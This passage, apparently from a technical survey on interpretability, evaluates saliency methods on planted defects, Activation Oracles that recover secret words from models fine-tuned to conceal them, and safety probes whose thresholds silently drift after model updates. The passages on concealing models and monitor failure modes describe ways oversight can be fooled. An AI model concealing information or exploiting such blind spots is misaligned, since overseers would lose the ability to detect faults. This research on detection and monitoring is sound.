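An explanation that uses a lookup table as its map can be right on every what-if question in the test and still be wrong about how the network works. In the two-step network, setting s to 5 always means setting the first unit to 5, whatever the input. With the lookup table, setting s to 5 changes the whole layer in a different way for each pair of inputs. The builder chose each change because it produces the desired output, whereas an intervention in Woodward's sense must affect the outcome only through the variable.

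Interventionist accounts don't rule this out by themselves, because they give few criteria for which variables are legitimate. Franklin-Hall's scarlet-or-cyan objection relies on this gap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all matching interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to decide which maps to allow is by how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict. The experiment with new names supports this view, though the two logic formulas show that generalizing to new inputs is not always enough.

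It also helps to treat the map as part of the explanation. The claim that some map aligns a network with the algorithm is true of almost every network that solves the task and of many that don't, so we learn very little about any one network from it. Naming a particular map makes the claim much more specific. That claim would almost certainly become false if someone randomized the weights and kept the same map. Untrained networks do well only because researchers fit a new map to each of them.

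An explanation with a short algorithm may not be simple once its map is counted, because the map can be more complicated than the network. Researchers can guard against this by limiting the maps before they see any scores, then repeating the whole search with the same limits on untrained copies of the network, as the null hypothesis proposal recommends for other methods.

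## Models given a known defect or secret

Randomizing a network's weights removes nearly everything it has learned, so it's hard to say exactly how an explanation should change. Researchers can run a more precise test by planting a defect. Suppose a bank trains one network on its real loan records and another on altered records in which every customer who repaid has a branch code ending in 7. If the second network learns to approve anyone with such a code, a good method should give the explanation "The branch code raised the score" for that network but not for the first. The bank can confirm that the second network uses the code by changing only the code on an application and checking whether the score changes.

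### The same images with different labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100,000 images therefore had two correct labels. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. The objects matter far more to the object network than to the scene network, and the object network's saliency maps should show this.

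Yang and Kim scored each method by taking the average importance it gave to the object's pixels in the object network and subtracting the average for the scene network. The subtraction prevents a method from doing well by rating every pixel as unimportant, since its score would then be 0. GradCAM scored highest of the saliency methods, and a method called TCAV did slightly better. The user supplies images with and without a concept, such as a dog, and TCAV finds the direction in the activations that separates them. It then measures how moving in that direction affects the network's answer.

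A second experiment varied how useful the dog was as a clue. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, including one whose training images showed dogs only in bamboo forests and another whose images showed them in every kind of scene. Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests lowered the first network's accuracy from 97% to 78%, but the second's only from 95% to 93%. The TCAV and GradCAM scores closely tracked the size of this drop across the networks. Guided backpropagation barely changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in its maps throughout.

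Defenders of guided backpropagation had argued that there might be good reasons for its maps to stay similar after randomization. Those arguments are harder to apply here because all the networks are fully trained and the experimenters measured how much each one relies on the dog. But the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. The plain gradient showed low contrast between networks, yet it was among the best at giving a pasted object less importance than the scenery it covered.

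### Misleading backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked which kinds of defects saliency maps can reveal. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal, so it had learned the background.

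Most of the 15 methods tested highlighted the background. Thirteen of them had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with a map that marks the whole background and nothing else. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second standard, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal. That standard is lenient, because a high score mainly shows that adding an animal doesn't change how the method treats the background.

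In another test, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with its correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, and they concluded that the maps might not help anyone find mislabeled images.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for backgrounds. A network may still classify a mislabeled dog as a dog, because the correctly labeled pictures outweigh the error. In that case, the network has not learned the defect in its training data. The wrong label has had little effect on how it processes that picture, so similar maps would be correct.

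The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They saw predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on mislabeled data. But people rejected the last network overwhelmingly because of its wrong predictions, not its maps. For the network that relied on backgrounds, most said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway.

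### Cues the user doesn't know about

While the researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations for users who don't, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, they trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty. They also planted two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the answer to the class paired with that cue in training more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

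When an X-ray contained the tag, the maps usually showed it. Their similarity to a map that marks only the tag was 0.65 for the gradient and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But for a normal network that ignored the tag, the scores were still 0.56 and 0.61. Some of the methods may have been responding to the tag's sharp edges. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

A user who doesn't know about the tag might look only at X-rays without one. The gradient maps of a normal network and a tag-reliant one had a similarity of 0.37 on these X-rays, and the guided backpropagation maps had a similarity of 0.75. The study concludes that none of the methods would reliably alert the user. The gradient maps did differ, since 0.37 is weak similarity on the study's own scale, but a user usually has no normal network to compare with and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

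Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showed that this similarity measure can be nearly useless. In a simple test with artificial explanations, the measure was 0.991 for ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for pure noise. They proposed training a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and tested the classifier on networks it hadn't seen.

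When the networks classified simple shapes and the planted cue was a stripe, the classifier was right 83% of the time from heatmaps, and 90% of the time on images that belonged to the planted class but had no stripe. The heatmaps therefore contain information that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from networks with the same planted cue, so building it requires already knowing the cue.

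Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who didn't know about possible cues did not clearly reject the faulty networks, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected them, with a median rating of 2 out of 5. TCAV can test whether a network uses the tag, but the user has to think of the tag first.

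### Asking a language model about activations

A tool that answers open questions could avoid this problem. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about a subject model's activations. A user can ask these oracles anything, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", whereas natural language autoencoders describe an activation without taking a question.

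In most of the experiments, the oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and training changes only the adapter. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the subject model's activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then ‖h‖ is 5 and the result is (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 2), because the oracle receives only the direction of v. Rescaling v in this way puts activations from different layers on the same scale. It also means that multiplying all of a subject model's activations by the same positive number wouldn't change the oracle's answers, which is desirable if the change doesn't affect the model's outputs.

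The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. In about 600,000, the oracle had to predict the text before or after the place the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, for example about whether a statement was true, and 64,000 were about the instructions the subject model had received. All the activations came from the original model. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, took about 10 hours on one processor.

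Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles, without further training, to fine-tuned copies of the original model. In one test, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracle had to give facts such as the person's favorite food. These facts were in the fine-tuned model's weights but not in the sentence, so an oracle that merely reconstructed the text would fail.

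Oracles for the three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These numbers are low, but it's unclear how high they could be, because the activations may not represent the facts reliably. The fine-tuned open models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

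Three other tests used models that kept secrets. In the first, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B helped users guess a word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing method that reads a model's internals. In the second, copies had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle was right 97% of the time. In the third, the oracle recovered 59% of hidden instructions, compared with 52% for the best competing method. On one of the three tests, a simpler method that uses only the conversation did better than the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty.

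### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning added, researchers can give the same text to the original and fine-tuned models and subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. If an activation is (2, 5, 1) in the original and (2, 5, 3) in the fine-tuned model, the difference is (0, 0, 2). Whatever the two have in common, including much of the meaning of the text, cancels out.

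Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the Activation Difference Lens to turn these activation differences into words. The method inserts the difference into a model's processing and reads the resulting output. It also adds the difference to the model's activations while the model generates text. Tuning the strength of this addition takes about 100 trial runs, because it works best when the text is almost incoherent.

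Karvonen and colleagues compared the two tools on six models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, promote dangerous sports or give bad medical advice. Each model processed a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the same kind of activation differences as the Activation Difference Lens and answered the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An automated investigator, which could also question both models, read the answers and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

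Investigations with either tool received an average grade of about 2, slightly better than those without access to activations. A grade of 2 means that the investigator identified the rough topic, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad, which is the part of the change an overseer would care about most. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the maximum, because most of the models behaved well outside their topic. But a better grade may have been possible, since the models still gave bad advice on their topic and the grading scheme gave a 3 for naming the topic and hinting that something was wrong. The result doesn't show which tool is better.

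The rescaling formula also gives a tiny difference between two models the same strength as a large one before it reaches the oracle, so the oracle's answer doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed the model. Researchers could test what an oracle returns when there is nothing important to find by giving it the difference between two models separated only by harmless fine-tuning.

### Training the oracle on the model with the secret

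Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the fine-tuned model made it worse at detecting what fine-tuning had added than training it on the original model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without stating it, training some copies to give hints and others to refuse attempts to extract the word. They also trained a separate oracle for each fine-tuned copy. All oracles received the same kinds of training questions, and only the model that supplied the activations differed.

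The table shows how often the oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words, for copies trained to give hints. In the neutral condition, the copy's reply was fixed text such as "I understand", so the reply contained no clue.

| Fine-tuning data | Reply | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a model with another secret | Oracle trained on a model with the same secret |
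|---|---|---|---|---|
| secret-word data only | hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| secret-word data only | neutral | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| half ordinary chat | hint | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| half ordinary chat | neutral | 84% | 33% | 15% |

Bersia and Gaintseva describe the effect as a blind spot for one word. This is true of the first row, but training on a model with any secret lowers recovery by 23 of the 59 percentage points. In the neutral condition with secret-word data only, an oracle trained on a model with another secret does almost as badly as one trained on a model with the same secret. Perhaps these oracles can still work out the word from a hint but have mostly lost the ability to find it without one.

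A test with two secrets supports the narrower claim about a particular word. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned a model on both "leaf" and "moon". When this model gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle trained on a leaf model assigned them 0.011 and 0.239, so the probability of "leaf" fell by a much larger proportion. The oracle trained on a moon model assigned them 0.069 and 0.143, so only the probability of "moon" fell.

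Every oracle did worse on the copies trained to refuse. With copies fine-tuned without ordinary chat, even the oracle trained on the original model found the word only 44% of the time when the user asked for a hint, and never when the user tried to extract it directly. An oracle's success at finding a secret therefore depends on what the subject model is doing at the time.

### Where the word gets lost

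The oracle might fail because information about the word never reaches it, or because it receives the information but doesn't turn it into the right answer. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the subject model had learned. With hints as input, the probe near the end of the network was right 94.3% of the time for the oracle trained on the original model and 93.0% for the one trained on a leaf model, compared with 20% for guessing.

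They also used the logit lens, which takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, scoring possible next tokens. With hints about "leaf", the median rank of "leaf" among about 152,000 tokens was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model and 8,788 in the oracle trained on a leaf model. It was between 15 and 367 in the oracles trained on models with other secrets. The drop in rank was small in the early layers and grew sharply in the later ones. The information therefore seems to reach the oracle but get lost before the oracle answers.

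The probes are weaker evidence for this than their accuracy suggests. Their training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe might be detecting some other trace of a model's fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for their subject-model probes, and it seems to apply to the oracles too. For the subject models, they found that probes trained on one version of a secret-word model also worked on other versions with the same word, which makes it less likely that they only detect individual models.

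The ablations give more direct evidence. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adapter from six of the oracle's 36 layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag" and "moon", the result was close to the probability from the oracle trained on the original model. For "leaf", the probability rose only from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 for that oracle. Removing the adapter from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, presumably because the oracle can't read activations without those changes.

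This shows that changes in the middle layers contribute to the failure. But the experiment used only oracles whose training model had the same secret as the subject model. Removing these layers might also help an oracle find other words, so the experiment doesn't show that these layers suppress one particular word.

A likely cause is that the secret leaves a trace in nearly all of the activations the oracle is trained on, while the correct answers to the training questions don't depend on it. The oracle can then ignore the trace without losing accuracy, and ignoring it may help. In interventionist terms, the secret is a variable that never varied during training, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. The oracle trained on the original model had no such trace to ignore.

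If this is right, retraining a monitoring tool that has fallen behind an updated model may hide exactly what the update added. A user might not notice, because the retrained tool could still seem confident. In one example with hints, the oracle trained on a leaf model gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the oracle trained on the original model did, but it gave "leaf" only 0.28.

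### Are planted changes too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a single narrow topic leaves unusually readable traces in a model's activations, often strongest in the first few words of a text. This is a problem for all tests of this kind, because a tool might easily find a planted secret and still miss a fault that developed during ordinary training. A plausible reason for the traces is that, for example, a model fine-tuned only on finance texts can reduce its errors by leaning toward finance all the time, without learning when finance is relevant.

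Mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data should weaken such traces, because a constant bias toward finance would make the model worse at those conversations. Karvonen and colleagues used 90% ordinary chat for their models with secret words or knowledge of the user's gender, and 50% for the models that gave bad advice.

The secret-word study allows a fairly direct check for the traces that Minder and colleagues warn about. Bersia and Gaintseva also subtracted the original model's average activation on unrelated requests, such as arithmetic questions, from the fine-tuned model's, and applied the logit lens to the difference. For copies trained to give hints using only secret-word data, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" ranked between about 350 and 750, and "flag" about 3,800. When half the training data was ordinary chat, all four ranked between about 20,000 and 39,000. "Book" ranked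 low in both cases. So the traces were present for most of the words, and the chat data removed much of them.

But an oracle doesn't necessarily benefit from such traces. The oracle trained on the original model never named the secret word on unrelated requests when it received the activations themselves instead of differences, even for models fine-tuned only on secret-word data. Adding chat data to the fine-tuning lowered the oracle's success with hints from 94% to 78%, which fits the objection, but raised its success with neutral text from 68% to 84%.

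Chat data can also weaken the defect that researchers want to detect. Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. When half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, only one of Karvonen and colleagues' six models still did this to a significant degree, in 18% of its answers. An investigator can't find misbehavior that the fine-tuning didn't produce, so a low grade may reflect a mild defect rather than a poor tool.

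Even with chat data, a planted change is simpler than most real ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their models changed in only a few respects, while the training that turns a language model into a commercial assistant changes many things at once. A tool's success in finding a planted secret is therefore weak evidence that it would find a natural fault. Failure is more informative because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, as Yang and Kim argue about their images with pasted dogs.

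## Monitoring probes kept in use after a model update

A tool that finds a planted secret has passed a test on one version of a model, and the developers will probably change that model again. This matters most for tools that check every conversation, as probes often do. A probe outputs a number, so researchers can measure exactly how an update changes it.

### From a score to an alarm

A linear probe computes a score s = w · x + b, where x is an activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To turn the probe into a monitor, a developer chooses a threshold T and an action to take when the score reaches it, such as blocking the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on these findings for the monitors it runs on public versions of Gemini. Gemini computes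 the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes made about as few errors as a Gemini model that read the same prompts, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, and its detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags. Raising the threshold T lowers both. Most prompts are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate means many false alarms, and developers often choose T to reach a fixed false-positive rate. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defenses against misuse, sets its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

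Researchers more often judge probes by AUROC, here the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of a harmful prompt and s⁻ the score of a harmless one. The threshold doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 4, and three harmful ones score 3, 5 and 6. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 4.5 flags two harmful prompts and no harmless ones. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.89, but the same threshold now flags all three harmful prompts and one harmless one.

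### Why a monitor can fail when its ranking is intact

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean of 3. The table shows what happens to this monitor if an update changes every score in the same way and nobody changes the threshold.

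| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| rises by one standard deviation | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| falls by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| multiplied by 1.3 | 4% | 89% | 0.98 |

A rise of one standard deviation produces nine times as many false alarms, which the operator will soon notice. A fall of the same size is more dangerous, because the monitor misses most harmful prompts and the operator sees only a welcome drop in alarms.

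A threshold can also miss its target false-alarm rate when the model hasn't changed. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will follow instructions planted in the documents it reads. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks gave them on 18.7 to 20.0% of new tasks. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Agents also give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5% at each of ten independent steps, the monitor will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless tasks. To tell whether an update caused a monitor to miss its target, one therefore has to know how well the monitor met the target before the update.

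### Which updates damage the ranking

Duan tested how often updates damage a probe's ranking in two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes served as four monitors, for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals. The refusal monitor separated requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan trained the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged after each of twelve updates.

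Five of the updates were forms of quantization, and the other seven were fine-tuning with adapters. One adapter taught the model to follow general instructions, another to behave safely, and a third to rewrite text without personal data. Duan tested each of these three both as a separate part and merged into the model's weights, which made six updates. The seventh used an adapter trained for safety on a quantized model. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, so with six layers and five probes per layer, there were 2,520 usable combinations.

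| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

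The 2,520 combinations come from only two models, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data, so the combinations are not independent tests. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same probes, which shows that merging makes no difference but adds little evidence about fine-tuning. The percentages could be quite different for other models, but the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models.

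Probes probably keep working after quantization because rounding the weights barely changes the activations they read. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. That seems incomplete, because doubling an activation and halving the weight that follows it also preserves every output but changes what a probe reads.

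Some monitors also degraded far more often than others. Over all twelve updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57.1% of combinations for personal data, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusals. Duan suggests that because personal data is a narrow property of the text, a model may represent it along directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handle personal data, but in a follow-up with three updates, the personal data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC under every one, including safety training. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was about refusals. The topic of the new training data therefore doesn't reliably predict which monitor will break.

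A small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger fall in detection at the low false-positive rates where monitors operate. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the figures were 0.014 and 11.7 points.

### Evidence that the signal moved

After fine-tuning, a model's activations may no longer contain the information a monitor needs, or may contain it in a form the old probe can't detect. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. In the median case, the new probe recovered 98.1% of the AUROC the old one had lost. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned specifically to lower a probe's score. An unchanged probe could become unreliable, but a newly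 trained one performed about as well as probes had on the original model.

A new probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because even an untrained network's activations may reveal that a message contains a phone number. Duan's other test is more informative because it keeps the old probe. It runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models and uses the pairs of activations to fit a matrix A that converts an activation x from the new model into the corresponding activation from the old one. The old probe then takes A · x as input instead of x.

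Of the 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this method, called realignment, repaired all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but many repairs did much better. For personal data, the best realigned probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the success depended on matching the two models' activations for the same text.

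A probe can also keep working when the activations change a good deal. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models developed from its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

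In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. This direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This can happen when the change is at right angles to the direction a probe measures. For example, suppose a probe uses only the first of two coordinates, and the difference between the averages changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15). The direction turns by 30 degrees, but the difference in the first coordinate is still 2.

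Even when a rotation does reduce the difference a probe sees, the ranking may suffer little. If the two groups' scores follow normal distributions with means d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

A 30-degree rotation that preserves the distance between the averages leaves the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. If d was 2 before the rotation, the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the measured angles predict. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, turned by similar amounts, so distillation seems to have changed these models' coordinates generally.

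Tsatsos's results look more reassuring than Duan's. Part of the reason may be that Tsatsos used XSTest, as did Duan's refusal monitor, the most stable of the four. But Bakker and Louizos (2026) also used XSTest in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, and the AUROC of ordinary probes, averaged across layers, fell by 0.051 to 0.097 after the models were fine-tuned on refusals. So whether a probe keeps working depends on the update and the model as well as on the property it detects.

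The false alarm rate of Tsatsos's probes also changed while their AUROC stayed stable. On another collection of prompts, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29 to 42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models.

### False alarms after released updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured what happens when a monitor keeps its threshold after a model update. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then switched to the next public version of the model. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, which gave 18 results.

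The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have met Duan's criteria for damage. The table shows the largest rise, when Mistral-7B v0.1 went from a base model to a chat model, and the one large fall, when that chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2.

| | Base model to chat model | Chat model 0.1 to 0.2 |
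|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.01% to 15.12% | fell to about a twentieth |
| Detection rate | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| AUROC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

For a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day, the first update would increase daily false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000. The second would halve the detection rate. Someone who checked only the AUROC would see nearly the same small fall both times.

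Eight of the ten large rises were among the nine results for updates to base models, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. The nine results for later versions and training stages included the other two large rises and the one fall. Shire and Kim formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update.

Changes in the mean and spread of the scores for harmless prompts explain most of the changes in the false-positive rate. Before seeing the results for the second group, Shire and Kim predicted that shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation would usually reproduce the new false-positive rate. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the new rate in 90.5% of 63 comparisons across several layers, compared with 73.0% for shifting alone. The calculation uses scores from the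 updated model, so it can't forecast the change before the update.

An operator can easily check whether a model update has changed a probe's false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, calculating the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimating the new rate from the normal distribution. In 156 comparisons from the first group, this check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised no flag in 89.8% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases with such a change. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

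The size of the problem depends on the target false-alarm rate. In the normal example, a rise of one standard deviation turns a 1% rate into 9%, a ninefold increase, but turns a 5% rate into 26%, only a fivefold increase. In Shire and Kim's data, the rate at least doubled in 10 results with a 1% target and in 5 with a 5% target. The looser target isn't safer as a result, because a smaller multiple of a higher rate can still mean more false alarms.

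### Realigning the activations or resetting the threshold

Duan found that realignment worked for ranking. Shire and Kim also tried realignment, keeping the old probe and threshold, but measured the false-positive rate. They fitted two kinds of map, one by ridge regression, which can rotate and stretch activations, and one that allows only rotations and reflections. They tested both on three groups of nine cases each. Two groups consisted of released updates, and the third of models they had fine-tuned themselves. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the more restricted map, it was off by that much in 6, 4 and 3 of the nine cases in the three groups.

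These findings are compatible with Duan's. The ranking in Shire and Kim's models was nearly intact before realignment, so realignment had little to repair, and the ranking remained good afterwards. A map can restore the order of the scores without restoring their exact values. If every mapped score were 0.8 times its old value, the AUROC would be unchanged, but the false-positive rate in the normal example would be 0.2% instead of 1%.

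Resetting the threshold is the more direct way to restore the false-positive rate. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chooses a new T that flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels and doesn't change the probe. Across the nine results in the first group, the average false-positive rate on other prompts after the reset was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

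The number of stored prompts matters. Gao gives a formula for the smallest number m of independent harmless examples that can guarantee a false-positive rate of at most α with a confidence of 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 stored prompts, and for a rate of 1% it's 299. With only the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, which may be too high for the probe to detect much. Shire and Kim used 1,000. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, or the new threshold will fit a different population from the one being monitored.

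Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. After the reset, the Mistral chat model's monitor detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% for the base model. Most of the extra detection after the update had come from flagging more prompts, harmful and harmless alike. If the ranking is damaged, a new threshold helps even less. Under the normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 detects about 6% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. An operator in that position needs realignment or a new probe before setting a new threshold.

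Training a new probe usually means collecting labels again. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) treats this as necessary for every new model. In its experiments on telling true statements from false ones, a probe on a model with 0.5 billion weights needed about 8,200 labels to reduce its error halfway from chance to its lowest level, while a probe on a model with 72 billion weights needed about 240. The paper measures error as 1 − AUROC, so its results don't show how many labels a reliable threshold requires. A retrained Activation Oracle can learn to ignore exactly what an update added, but a retrained probe has the advantage that it would do badly in training if it ignored the property in its labels.

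### A stable property in an unstable code

People who rely on a monitor often treat several claims as one. They may believe that the model's activations carry information about harmfulness, that a certain weighted sum of the activations is higher for harmful prompts, and that a sum above 2.33 justifies an alarm. A model update can make some of these claims false while others remain true.

| Claim | All scores shift | The direction moves | The information disappears |
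|---|---|---|---|
| Some linear probe can read the property | true | true | false |
| The old probe ranks prompts well | true | false | false |
| The old threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts | false | usually false | usually false |

In interventionist terms, the claim that some probe can read the property is the most stable of the three, because it doesn't mention the numbers the model uses. It's also the least informative, since nobody can decide which conversation to flag from knowing only that some probe would work. The other two claims depend on the model's internal code, much as Galileo's law depends on the earth's mass, so they can become false when an update changes the code.

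Hitchcock and Woodward fix a fragile generalization by including the missing variable, and resetting the threshold can be seen as an example. It replaces "flag any score above 2.33", which is right for one version of the model, with "flag any score higher than 99% of harmless prompts get from the current model", which stays right however an update shifts or stretches the scores. The new rule is equally precise, but using it requires measuring the current model's scores on harmless prompts.

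Bakker and Louizos apply a similar idea to the probe itself. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations in the same model. For example, the activation (3, 4) makes angles of about 53 and 37 degrees with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If an update rotates all the activations together, these angles stay the same even though the coordinates change, so a probe that reads the angles gives the same score as before. The operator has to run the anchors through each new model but doesn't have to label anything.

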